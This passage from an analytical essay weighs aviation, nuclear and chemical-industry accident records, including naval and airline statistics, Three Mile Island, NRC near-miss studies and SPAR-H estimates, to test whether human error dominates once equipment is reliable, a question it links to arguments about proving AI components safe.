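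The naval comparison uses the lopsided rule described above, with environmental causes added to the mechanical column, so every joint accident enlarges the human share. The same rule can make people seem to improve more than they did, because better equipment removes joint accidents from the human column. In the invented example, the two columns start out equal and no pilot gets better, yet the human column falls by 54 percent while the mechanical one falls by 90 percent. The Navy's figures are close to these.

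Wiegmann and Shappell suspected that human error accidents fell more because aircraft improved than because of programmes for aircrew, since a mechanical failure gives people more opportunities to make mistakes. This is plausible, but confirming it would require a separate count of accidents that involved both mechanical failure and human error, which the two-column figures don't provide.

*Human Error and Crew Resource Management Failures in Naval Aviation Mishaps*, Wiegmann and Shappell's review of Class A accidents to tactical jets and helicopters from 1990 to 1996, gives some idea of how much the rule matters. Over 75 percent of the accidents involved human error at least in part, but only 70 percent of those involved errors by aircrew, or a little over half of all the accidents. Alkov had put pilot error at slightly less than half of the causes.

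The same review casts doubt on the claim that purely mechanical accidents had been "virtually eliminated" by 1992. If they had, nearly every accident around that time should have involved human error, yet up to a quarter of those it reviewed did not. The review left out less serious accidents and other types of aircraft, which may explain the gap. The mix of aircraft does matter. Shappell and Wiegmann (1994), in *Upon Closer Inspection...U.S. Naval Aviation Mishaps 1977-1992*, found that the overall trends came mainly from single-pilot aircraft, and warned that pooled figures could mislead.

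### The failures that crews catch

These figures cover only accidents, so they omit the occasions when somebody prevented one. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, compare this gap to a problem from the Second World War. Analysts had plotted the bullet holes on returning aircraft and wanted to put armour where the holes clustered. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident investigators have the opposite sample, since they study the flights that went wrong and rarely look at the others.

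Investigators may mistake something ordinary for a cause. In a study that Holbrook and colleagues describe, only 12.4 percent of more than 10 million flights into American airports fully kept to the height and route of the published arrival procedure. Pilots may have had good reasons to deviate, such as avoiding a storm. Because most safe flights also deviate, finding a deviation after a crash does not show that it caused the crash.

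On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit birds shortly after taking off from LaGuardia Airport and lost power in both engines. The crew landed in the Hudson River. The aircraft was destroyed, but all 155 people on board survived, and AeroSafety World (2009) credited the crew's decisions, training and experience. Under the naval rule this would be an environmental accident. The count does not record the crew's good decisions, although a bad one would have made this a human error accident.

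It is harder to say how often crews prevent accidents. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) analysed 14 accidents in which the crew had averted the worst outcome. Pilots adapted checklists that did not fit the situation and, when a failure was entirely new, worked out a response by trial and error. The researchers chose these cases because the crews had succeeded, so the sample cannot show how often they fail.

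The usual figure for malfunctions on normal flights comes from a 2013 report by a working group of government and industry experts. As Chandra and colleagues describe it, malfunctions were a "threat" to managing the flight path on 20 percent of normal flights. Holbrook and colleagues put it more strongly, writing that 20 percent of flights have malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", but crews do not always have to act on a threat.

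In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the Air Line Pilots Association's magazine, a NASA team used the 80 percent figure for human error to estimate how often pilots keep flights safe. From 2007 to 2016 there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for each accident. If pilots intervened on a fifth of those flights, they made about 126,000 interventions per accident. If human error contributes to 80 percent of accidents, that is about 157,000 for each accident involving human error, which matches the team's published result.

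Most of the interventions in that count probably did not prevent an accident. The working group found that malfunctions were a factor in only 15 percent of the 26 accidents it studied, compared with 20 percent of normal flights. These numbers could mean that most malfunctions are harmless or that crews handle them very well. Still, if just one intervention in 157,000 prevented an accident, crews would prevent as many accidents as human error contributes to.

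Holbrook and colleagues argue that nobody can estimate how safe fully autonomous aircraft would be without knowing what pilots contribute to safety now. People who want to remove pilots sometimes overlook this and reason from the accident figures alone. Uber, in its plans for air taxis, noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible.

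Let *C* be the rate of accidents that crews prevent. Removing crews without replacing them would eliminate the human-only accidents, which occur at rate *H*, but would add accidents at rate *C*. Most joint accidents would still occur, because a failure that a crew mishandled would usually have gone unhandled without them. The crews' net contribution to safety is therefore roughly *C* − *H*. Accident records provide an estimate of *H* but not of *C*, so crews may prevent far more accidents than they cause even when human error accounts for a very high share of recorded accidents.

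Better components change this balance. Sarter and colleagues expect hidden faults in hardware and software to be one reason airliners will still need pilots. If proofs removed many of those faults, crews would have fewer failures to catch, and *C* would fall while *H* stayed the same. Crews who prevent many more accidents than they cause in an unreliable aircraft could, with the same skill, cause more than they prevent in one that almost never fails. They would still have to deal with outside hazards that proofs can't remove, such as the birds that struck Flight 1549.

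## The aviation record

Airline accidents should provide the best evidence for the second premise, that human and organizational failures cause most of the accidents that remain once equipment is reliable. Airliners have become far more reliable, governments investigate nearly every serious crash, and manufacturers publish accident totals each year. But even if people cause most accidents, their share may not have grown, and neither a majority nor a growing share would show whether better equipment can prevent their mistakes from causing crashes.

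### How flying became safer

According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), large commercial jets had 645 fatal accidents between 1959 and 2025, only 31 of them in the last ten years. Airlines made 22 percent more flights in that decade than in the one before, and the fatal accident rate fell by 60 percent. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts turboprops and reports an average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025. At that rate, someone who took one flight every day would be in a fatal accident about once in 15,000 years.

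Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations by cockpit technology. The rates below are the last ten-year averages Airbus gives for each generation.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Jet engines, dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
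| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

In the 1970s the industry also began to work on crew resource management, training that teaches pilots to share out tasks, check each other and speak up when the captain is making a mistake. It became standard practice in the 1980s. It is meant to prevent accidents like the Everglades crash, in which the whole crew was working on one light bulb.

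The table can't show how much each of these changes contributed. The first generation's figure dates from about 1981 and the fourth's from 2025, and training, regulation and air traffic control improved for all aircraft between those years. Airbus itself credits regulation, safety culture and training as well as technology. It also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79 percent of the fourth generation's flights in 2025.

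Comparing the third generation with the fourth is fairer because their averages cover the same ten years. Fourth-generation aircraft had fatal accidents less than a third as often. Some of that gap may still come from differences between airlines, if older jets tend to go to airlines with less money for training and maintenance.

### What the crews did wrong

Overall rates don't show what people contributed, so researchers have to go back to the individual reports. HFACS, Shappell and Wiegmann's coding scheme, separates errors from violations and then divides the errors by what went wrong:

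- Skill-based errors: the pilot forgets or botches something practised, such as setting the flaps before takeoff.
- Decision errors: the pilot does what he or she meant to do, but the plan was bad, such as trying to reach the runway before a thunderstorm does.
- Perceptual errors: the pilot misjudges height, speed or distance, for example over dark water.
- Violations: the pilot knowingly breaks a rule, for example by descending below the minimum height with no runway in sight.

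Wiegmann and Shappell found skill-based errors in about 60 percent of the 119 crashes they studied, decision errors in 29 percent, violations in 27 percent, and perceptual errors in 14 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because one crash can involve more than one of these.

Most of these crashes, then, involved trained people making mistakes in tasks they knew how to do. This is fairly good news for designers, because pilots would welcome a system that detects when they have forgotten the flaps but may look for a way around one that stops them from breaking a rule on purpose.

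The NTSB had named the crew as a cause in all 119 crashes before the coding began, so these shares are not evidence that crews cause most accidents.

In *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2006) extended the work to cover the environment as well as crews, supervisors and organizations. They attributed most causal factors to the crew and the environment together, and far fewer to supervisors or organizations. This comes closer to supporting the premise, but weather and darkness are not human failures, and the organizational count may again be low because the NTSB investigates smaller accidents only briefly.

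### A share that fell

The clearest evidence against a steadily rising human share comes from American airlines. In *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps*, Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008) reviewed NTSB reports on 558 mishaps from 1983 to 2002, noted whether the pilots had made an error, and calculated rates per 10 million flights.

| Mishaps per 10 million flights | 1983–87 | 1998–2002 | Change |
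|---|---|---|---|
| With pilot error | 14.2 | 8.5 | −40% |
| Without pilot error | 19.8 | 25.2 | +27% |
| All mishaps | 34.0 | 33.7 | −1% |
| Share with pilot error | 42% | 25% | |
| While standing | 2.5 | 6.0 | +140% |
| During pushback | 0 | 3.1 | |

Pilot error appeared in fewer than half of the mishaps at the start of the study period and in a quarter by the end. The biggest improvements were in judgment and teamwork. Mishaps involving poor decisions fell from 6.2 to 1.8 per 10 million flights, mostly because pilots made fewer bad decisions about weather. Mishaps involving poor crew interaction fell by 68 percent. Baker and colleagues thought the reason might be better training and technology that makes good decisions easier.

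But "mishap" covers a flight attendant breaking an ankle in turbulence and a tug pushing an airliner into a parked one, as well as crashes that kill everybody on board. Minor accidents make up a large part of any such count. Of the 36 accidents in Boeing's list for 2025, ten were tail strikes on landing in which nobody was hurt, and only three were fatal.

Ground events can explain the whole rise in mishaps without pilot error. Mishaps while the aircraft was standing or being pushed back rose by 6.6 per 10 million flights, more than the total rise of 5.4 in mishaps without pilot error. If none of these ground mishaps involved pilot error, the rate of the remaining mishaps without pilot error fell slightly, from 17.3 to 16.1.

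The pilots' share still falls, from 45 to 35 percent. Even if pilots were at fault in every ground mishap in the first period and in none in the last, the share would fall from 37 to 35 percent. Turbulence injuries don't support a rising trend either. Excluding them would raise the pilots' share in both periods but would hardly change the 40 percent fall in the rate of mishaps involving pilot error.

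So the broad definition exaggerates the fall in the share but doesn't account for all of it. The study can't show whether pilots also became less important in the worst accidents, because it gives a pushback collision the same weight as a crash with 200 deaths.

Accidents in the other row can also involve human error. A tug driver who misjudges a wingtip has made one, and so has the manager who sent out the tug with nobody to watch the wing. Baker and colleagues' figures therefore count against the claim that *operators* dominate what remains, but they are much weaker evidence against the second premise, which as stated covers everyone's errors.

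The naval record showed the opposite trend, with the human share rising as mechanical accidents nearly disappeared. The two trends are compatible because the direction depends on what an industry has already fixed. American airlines already had reliable aircraft in 1983, so mechanical failures had less room to fall, while pilots could still improve a good deal.

### Equipment that catches pilots' mistakes

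Some of the biggest improvements came from equipment built to counter pilot error. Investigators call it "controlled flight into terrain" when a crew flies an aircraft that is still under control into the ground, water or an obstacle, usually without knowing where they are or how low. Because the aircraft is often working perfectly, reports have tended to blame the pilots.

A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground. If the path leads into a hillside, the system sounds an alarm while there is still time to climb. Airbus finds that the rate of fatal terrain crashes was 87 percent lower for the third generation of jets than for the second. The third generation introduced both the warning system and electronic navigation displays.

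The 87 percent comes from a before-and-after comparison of aircraft, and several things changed at once. Navigation displays help pilots avoid getting lost, so the alarm can't account for all of the improvement. Second-generation aircraft also did much of their flying in earlier decades, with worse radar and less training. The figure is better read as the combined effect of these changes, including terrain warnings.

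Fourth-generation aircraft are meant to prevent a different kind of accident, loss of control in flight. The pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. With flight-envelope protection, the computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. For example, if a pilot tries to raise the nose too far, the computers stop it before the wings lose lift.

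Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents was 91 percent lower for fourth-generation aircraft than for third-generation aircraft. Fourth-generation aircraft had no such accidents in the last decade. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, were 60 percent less common, which Airbus links to systems that help crews manage speed and height on approach.

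Airbus's definition of loss of control excludes accidents that were primarily due to a failed component, so a fall in this category can't simply mean that fewer parts broke. If the computers contributed to the fall, they did so by changing what happened when crews handled an aircraft badly or the weather upset it.

The difference between the two systems matters for the third premise, that component proofs cannot reduce human failures. A terrain warning alerts the pilot to a mistake and leaves the pilot to correct it. Envelope protection prevents the harmful result even if the pilot keeps pulling back. An engineer could therefore try to prove that the control software never lets the aircraft exceed a certain angle, provided that the sensors are right. The guarantee fails when the sensors are wrong, as it did on Air France 447 in 2009, and software that acts on a bad sensor reading can itself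 endanger the aircraft, as on the Boeing 737 MAX.

For the same reasons as before, it is uncertain how much of the 91 percent fall is due to envelope protection. But if other changes accounted for half of the fall, the protection would still have prevented about 45 of every 100 such accidents. Equipment would then have had a very large effect on crashes that reports had often attributed to pilots.

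### Three crashes in 2025

Three recent disasters show how hard it is to put a modern accident in one column.

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first cited failures by the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the probable cause quoted in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*. The agency had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed such routes, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The NTSB also blamed the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other.

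The NTSB also criticized the Army's safety oversight and risk management in a summary of its findings, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists contributing factors that include the helicopter flying above its published altitude, a blocked radio call to the helicopter, and limitations in both aircraft's collision-avoidance systems.

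An analyst who counts any accident involving an operator's error as human error would include this one because of the altitude, while an analyst who classifies accidents by their main finding would call it organizational. An investigator in 1942 or 1972 might well have looked no further than the helicopter crew.

The second disaster was Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed about 35 seconds after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. The crash killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. According to The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026), investigators have found that the switches controlling fuel to the engines moved to "cutoff". The engines lost power, and attempts to restart them failed because the aircraft was too low.

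There is still no official explanation for why the switches moved. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reported in July that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the mechanism that locks the switches, but were still examining the thrust control module. Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026) reported that the Indian government told the Supreme Court in November that the investigation was in its final stage. The court was hearing a petition from the captain's father for an independent inquiry. Mohanty's *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'* (2026) reported that a lawyer for the petitioner said the final report was not yet public.

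A sound lock makes one mechanical explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out others or establish what anybody did or intended. Concluding from it that a pilot must have moved the switches would again stop the search too early.

The crash is also missing from Boeing's and Airbus' 2025 statistics because its cause is still unclassified. It killed about three times as many people as all the accidents on Boeing's list for that year combined. Including it would raise Airbus' fatal accident rate for 2025 from 0.09 to about 0.11 per million flights. It would also slightly raise the very low rate for fourth-generation aircraft, which include the 787.

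The third crash began with a broken part. On 4 November 2025, the left engine of UPS flight 2976, a 34-year-old MD-11 freighter, came off the wing during takeoff from Louisville. The three pilots and 12 people on the ground died. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) describes documents from the NTSB's investigation about a bearing in the mount that holds the engine to the wing.

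Boeing had recommended detailed inspections of that area years earlier, but UPS never required them. UPS replied that Boeing had wrongly said a failed bearing would not endanger the flight. At hearings in May, officials from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledged misunderstanding the risk. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for both the NTSB and the FAA, thought that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company shared responsibility. The NTSB has not yet reached its own conclusion, and in July Funk expected the final report in late 2026 or early 2027.

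| | Official position | Equipment | Operators | Organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington collision | Final report published | Limits of collision-avoidance systems | Helicopter above its published altitude | FAA in the probable cause; Army also criticized |
| Air India 171 | Cause not yet published | No fault found in switch locks; other parts under examination in July | No finding of fault published | No finding of fault published |
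| UPS 2976 | Cause not yet published | Engine mount failed | No finding of fault published | Evidence of missed inspections and misjudged risk |

Three accidents are far too few to support a percentage, especially since these were among the year's deadliest. But they show that equipment still fails catastrophically, even though the industry has worked on the problem for seventy years.

### Who dominates, and what equipment can do about it

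If "people" includes managers, manufacturers and regulators, the record supports the claim that people account for most of the causes of accidents. In the major American aviation reports, individuals and organizations together made up about 85 percent of the causes and factors that Johnson and Holloway counted. But a category that broad also includes many equipment failures. The UPS bearing failure was mechanical, but it also involved an inspection that nobody required and a risk that Boeing misjudged. Investigators who look for human decisions like these can find them behind almost any broken part.

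Pilots are the closest match to the users in the argument about AI, but the case that pilot error dominates accidents is much weaker. Pilot error appeared in only a quarter of the airline mishaps at the end of the period Baker and colleagues studied. It may well matter more in fatal crashes, but the HFACS shares aren't enough to establish that.

Aviation shows no general trend to carry over to AI. The share of accidents attributed to human error rose in the Navy, while the share attributed to pilots fell in the airlines, and both happened as flying became safer. Someone who expects authorized users to account for a growing share of AI accidents needs a reason to think that AI components will improve faster than the way people use them.

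The evidence on remedies is the most useful part of the record, and it counts against the third premise. Terrain crashes and losses of control were standard examples of pilot error, and both became far rarer in aircraft with equipment designed to prevent them. This doesn't show that equipment can deal with every kind of mistake. Airbus excludes sabotage and suicide from its counts, so its figures don't cover people who mean to do harm. The rule for terrain warnings was also unusually easy to write. Hardly any airline pilot means to fly into a mountain, so the system can treat a path into one as a mistake, whatever the pilot's destination.

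## The nuclear record

Nuclear plants, like modern airliners, have equipment that acts on its own when something goes wrong. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators reduced it.

### Three Mile Island

In this kind of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank called the pressurizer, partly filled with steam, keeps the pressure steady. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held.

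At 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up, the pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as designed. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that a valve had received a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979).

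About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, even though the pressure was falling, and the operators concluded that the system was getting too full. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. They cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Water in the reactor soon began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer, which seemed to confirm their conclusion. Eventually the water fell below the top of the core, and the fuel overheated.

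Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, and the commission expected a negligible effect on physical health, but the reactor was severely damaged. The valve failure and the operators' actions jointly caused that damage. The core would have survived even with the valve open if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, and the episode would have been a minor nuisance if the valve had closed.

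The same kind of valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. There too, the level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. No harm resulted, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that the same mistake could be very serious in other circumstances and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An engineer at another utility and an official at the U.S. regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), raised the same problem, but no instructions reached the operators.

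Even the misleading light came from an attempt to learn from experience. The utility had installed it after the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island a year earlier.

An analyst could therefore file this accident under any of four headings:

| Kind of cause | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Equipment | The feedwater pumps stopped and the relief valve stuck open |
| Operators | They cut the emergency cooling and missed other signs of a leak |
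| Design | The light showed the signal instead of the valve's position; more than 100 alarms went off, with no way to silence the unimportant ones |
| Organizations | Nobody passed on the lesson of Davis-Besse; training was poor and procedures were confusing |

Other investigators had named "operator error" as the fundamental cause. The commission agreed that the operators could have kept the accident small, but thought this did not explain why they acted as they did. It called the basic problems "people-related", by which it meant the companies and the regulator as well as the operators. Given the deficiencies it found, it thought an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable". Yet the report also calls inappropriate operator action the major factor that made the incident serious, so either side of the dispute between Dekker's old and new views can cite it.

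The accident also bears on the premise that component proofs cannot reduce human failures. An engineer could have proved that the emergency pumps would start when the pressure fell, but the core would still have melted because the operators had the authority to turn the pumps down. They needed that authority because too much water can also cause trouble. A rule that stopped them from turning the pumps down only while water was boiling in the reactor might have saved the core. The control room displayed the pressure and the temperature, but no instrument combined them to show that the water was turning to steam. As with the B-17's levers, designers would first have had to know about the mistake, and Babcock & Wilcox had that information in a memorandum.

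Regulators had not looked for human error because they concentrated on equipment. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, told the commission that people in the industry had thought of the operator as "a force for good", so leaving operators out of a safety analysis seemed cautious.

### Forty-eight near misses

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to yield useful percentages, so regulators also study events that could have become accidents. For the NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002), analysts at a national laboratory in Idaho examined 48 such events at American plants, nearly all from 1992 to 1997.

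The study selected events by *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that the core would have been damaged given everything that had already gone wrong. If a plant loses its outside power supply while one of its two backup generators is under repair, for example, an analyst marks the supply and that generator as failed in a computer model of the plant, then adds up the chances of all the further failures that would lead to core damage. The total, say 1 in 10,000, is the event's conditional probability. The study's threshold was 1 in 100,000. Subtracting the plant's ordinary risk over the same period gives the risk that the event added.

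The event with the highest probability, about 1 in 190, happened at Wolf Creek in Kansas in January 1996. Slushy ice formed in the plant's cooling water and froze the screens at the intake. The warming line designed to prevent this was inadequate. Engineers had not properly tested their assumptions about ice, and the plant had not acted on industry warnings. The operators then failed to recognize what was happening.

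In 11 of the 48 events, no human action was among the root causes. In the other 37, the analysts counted 270 errors.

| Kind of error | Latent | Active | Total | Share of the 37 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 31 | 41 | 72 | 54% |
| Design and design changes | 67 | 3 | 70 | 81% |
| Maintenance | 54 | 4 | 58 | 76% |
| Failure to act on known problems | 33 | 0 | 33 | 41% |
| Procedures | 25 | 1 | 26 | 38% |
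| Management and supervision | 10 | 1 | 11 | 30% |
| All | 220 | 50 | 270 | |

Latent errors, those made before the event began, outnumbered active ones by more than four to one. Operations staff made only 72 of the 270 errors, and 31 of those were latent. The other 41, their active errors, are the closest equivalent to a pilot's mistake and account for about 15 percent of the total. Designers, maintenance workers, procedure writers and managers made almost three-quarters of the errors. That fits Reason's figures from a decade earlier, in which only about 8 percent of root causes began with the operators.

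However, the ratio counts errors and does not measure how much danger each kind caused. Events with more errors were not riskier on average. Two events, at Indian Point in New York and Oconee in South Carolina, accounted for at least 20 errors each. Most events involved a design error, but the analysts could link more maintenance and operations errors than design errors directly to the failures in their risk models.

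Human errors matter so much in reactors partly because they can defeat backups. If each of two generators fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000. But at the South Texas plant, workers made mistakes in a task common to both diesel generators, and both became unavailable. When the same crew is likely to repeat a mistake, the chance of losing both generators is much closer to the chance of a single mistake than to 1 in 10,000. Adding spare equipment therefore removes a good deal of the risk from random breakdowns but much less of the risk from shared errors. Human error would then plausibly make up a larger share of the risk that remains.

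### How much of the risk was human

The analysts could model only 23 of the 37 events, since the others involved conditions that their models did not cover. For each one they calculated the human contribution as:

human contribution = (*P*ₕ − *P*₀) / (*P* − *P*₀)

Here *P* is the conditional core damage probability, *P*₀ is the plant's ordinary risk, and *P*ₕ is the part of *P* that the analysts attributed to people. At Haddam Neck in Connecticut, for example, people accounted for 48 percent of the added risk.

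The analysts give the average contribution as 62 percent, but the 23 values in their table average 92 percent, and 19 of them are 100 percent. The analysts may have counted the 11 events with no human role as zeros, which would lower the average to 62 percent.

Both averages depend on a generous rule. The analysts asked five questions about each failed component, such as whether inadequate maintenance had influenced its chance of failing. If they answered yes to any of them, they counted the failure as 100 percent human. If a pump was already wearing out and poor maintenance made its failure slightly more likely, the failure would count entirely as human error. The analysts called the method a screening analysis.

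They also favoured well-documented events in which people were likely to have played a notable part, and acknowledged that this skewed the results. People contributed to 37 of the 48 events, or 77 percent. That is close to aviation's "70 to 80 percent", but it does not show how often people contribute to reactor events in general. The 81 percent for design errors covers only the 37 events with a human role. As a share of all 48, it is about 63 percent.

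The study supports the second premise, that people and organizations account for most of what remains, but only if designers and managers are included. Because it has no earlier period for comparison, it cannot show that the human share grew as equipment improved. It also leaves out the good that people did. The NRC analysts point out that operating crews successfully ended every one of these events.

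### Has the pattern held?

The four-to-one ratio appears in several other documents, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000) cited it from preliminary results of the same work, two years before the full study came out. Ghosh and Apostolakis, in *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2005), reprinted the breakdown of the same 37 events.

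Analysts from the same laboratory made a second count for the NRC's *Human Performance Characterization in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2002), this time from inspection reports, and found three latent errors for every active one. This gives the first count some support, but a team that has just used one set of categories may well find the same things again.

*An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) gives an older figure that is much lower than Reason's. It reports that human performance problems accounted for 51 percent of 180 significant nuclear events in 1983 and 1984. These are apparently the same events whose root causes Reason judged at least 92 percent man-made. The lower figure leaves out design flaws and badly made equipment, which account for much of the difference.

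Two later cases fit the pattern. In 2002, inspectors at Davis-Besse, the site of the unheeded 1977 warning, found that leaking boric acid had eaten away about 70 pounds of steel from the reactor vessel's lid. In places only a thin steel liner still held in the pressure. This could happen without any mistake in the control room. The corrosion had gone on for years, and clogged air filters had been among the warning signs. The plant's own investigators blamed an inadequate focus on safety and noted that senior staff received bonuses that rewarded production more than safety.

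In 2003, 30 fuel elements were severely damaged in a cleaning tank at Paks in Hungary. The tank's cooling was badly designed, and the water could begin to boil within nine minutes if the flow stopped. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Hungarian regulator cited a rushed schedule and weak safety management.

These counts and cases are all more than twenty years old. The NRC analysts thought that new maintenance rules and better programmes for correcting known problems might already be reducing latent errors, but they had no evidence of this yet. The four-to-one ratio is best read as describing American plants in the 1990s.

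### Putting a number on people

Nuclear engineers estimate how often operators will fail rather than try to prove that they will act correctly. A *probabilistic risk assessment* lists the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor and calculates how likely each one is. *Human reliability analysis* supplies the probabilities of the human errors in those combinations.

The approach goes back to the 1974 Reactor Safety Study, which found that small leaks were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks regulators were preparing for, and could do just as much damage. By 1979 American plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation. The President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected by then. The NRC had not systematically used the study when it reviewed plant designs.

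SPAR-H, one of the simpler methods, starts with a basic error probability and multiplies it by factors for the conditions. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, set out five steps:

1. Decide whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Nearly every task involves some diagnosis.
2. Rate eight conditions, including the available time, stress, training and procedures.
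3. Multiply the basic probability by the factor for each condition.
4. Adjust for dependence, since one mistake can make the next more likely.
5. Apply a minimum, so that the result is not unrealistically small.

Suppose a crew has to realize that a relief valve is stuck open and then close a backup valve. The basic probability of error is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for a simple action such as pressing a button. Stress is high, which doubles both probabilities, and the procedures are poor, which multiplies both by 5. But the crew has 35 minutes for a diagnosis that normally takes 20, and this extra time multiplies the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 0.1. Everything else is normal, and no earlier mistake affects the task. Then:

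- Diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.01
- Action: 0.001 × 2 × 5 = 0.01
- Total: about 0.02, or 1 in 50

A second analyst might agree about everything except the time, and estimate that the crew has 28 minutes for the diagnosis. In SPAR-H, time normally counts as "extra" only if it exceeds 30 minutes, so this analyst would use a factor of 1 instead of 0.1. The diagnosis probability rises to 0.1 and the total to 0.11, or about 1 in 9. This seven-minute difference makes the predicted failure rate more than five times higher. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts about such threshold effects, and accept that nobody can draw a sharp line between normal and extra time.

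### Testing the predictions

*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of how well such methods work. Nine teams of analysts visited an American plant, interviewed its trainers and predicted how often crews would fail at particular tasks. Most of the methods had two teams each, so the researchers could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analysts. Four crews then faced the emergencies in the plant's training simulator. All four failed the hardest task, and three failed the next hardest. None failed the other two, although only three crews provided results for the easiest.

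The teams ranked the tasks by difficulty fairly well, but their probability estimates were less consistent. For most tasks, estimates from two teams using the same method were within about a factor of ten of each other, though SPAR-H teams agreed less well than teams using the other methods. Many teams underestimated the probability of failure on the hardest task. Estimates for the easiest task also varied widely, which suggests that analysts do not agree on how often a good crew fails in good conditions.

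Much of the variation came from analysts' judgments about how to apply a method. Teams that analysed a task in more detail did not necessarily predict the results better. The NRC later developed a family of methods called IDHEAS, partly to reduce the differences between analysts.

Testing four crews can show that the predicted error rate for a hard task is far too low, but it provides almost no information about rare errors. If crews fail once in 100 attempts, three crews in a row will succeed 97 percent of the time, so three successes cannot distinguish that rate from 1 in 10,000. Testing a predicted rate of 1 in 1,000 would take thousands of simulator runs. The strong conclusion about AI requires comparing the size of users' errors with other risks, but even the nuclear industry, with its trained crews, written procedures and realistic simulators, can often estimate its operators' error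 rates only to within a factor of ten.

The calculations also concentrate on what operators do once an emergency has begun, whereas most of the errors in the NRC study came earlier. Most latent errors enter a risk assessment only through the failure rates of equipment. If a technician installs a seal badly and the pump fails, the only effect on the model is a slightly higher failure rate for the pump. The model's estimate of total risk may still be about right, but it will probably underestimate how much safer the plant would be if people made fewer mistakes.

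## The process-industry record

In refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms, pumps wear out, pipes corrode and valves stick often enough that equipment failure still rivals human error as the leading cause in accident reports.

This makes the process industries a hard case for the second premise, that human and organizational failures account for most of the remaining accidents where equipment became reliable. Their equipment never became as reliable as an airliner's, so their record can't strictly refute the premise, but we can use it to test the explanation behind it. If people cause most accidents because the machines have improved, the share caused by people should be noticeably smaller in an industry whose machines still break.

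### Eighty-one chemical releases

Since 2020, American plants have had to report to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal investigation agency, any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or more than $1 million in property damage. *From Reports to Insights*, a July conference paper by Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026), analysed 81 of these releases from March 2020 to January 2025. They killed 14 people, seriously injured 65 and caused $3.5 billion in damage. About two-thirds happened in refineries and chemical plants, and most of the others in food factories, paper mills and utilities.

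For each release, the researchers drew a chain of the events, decisions and existing conditions that led to it. From a list of 18 factors, they chose one that had led directly to the release as the primary factor and classed any others as secondary. Asset integrity, roughly the physical soundness of the equipment, was the primary factor in 22 releases. Human and organizational factors were primary in 19, and operating procedures in 11.

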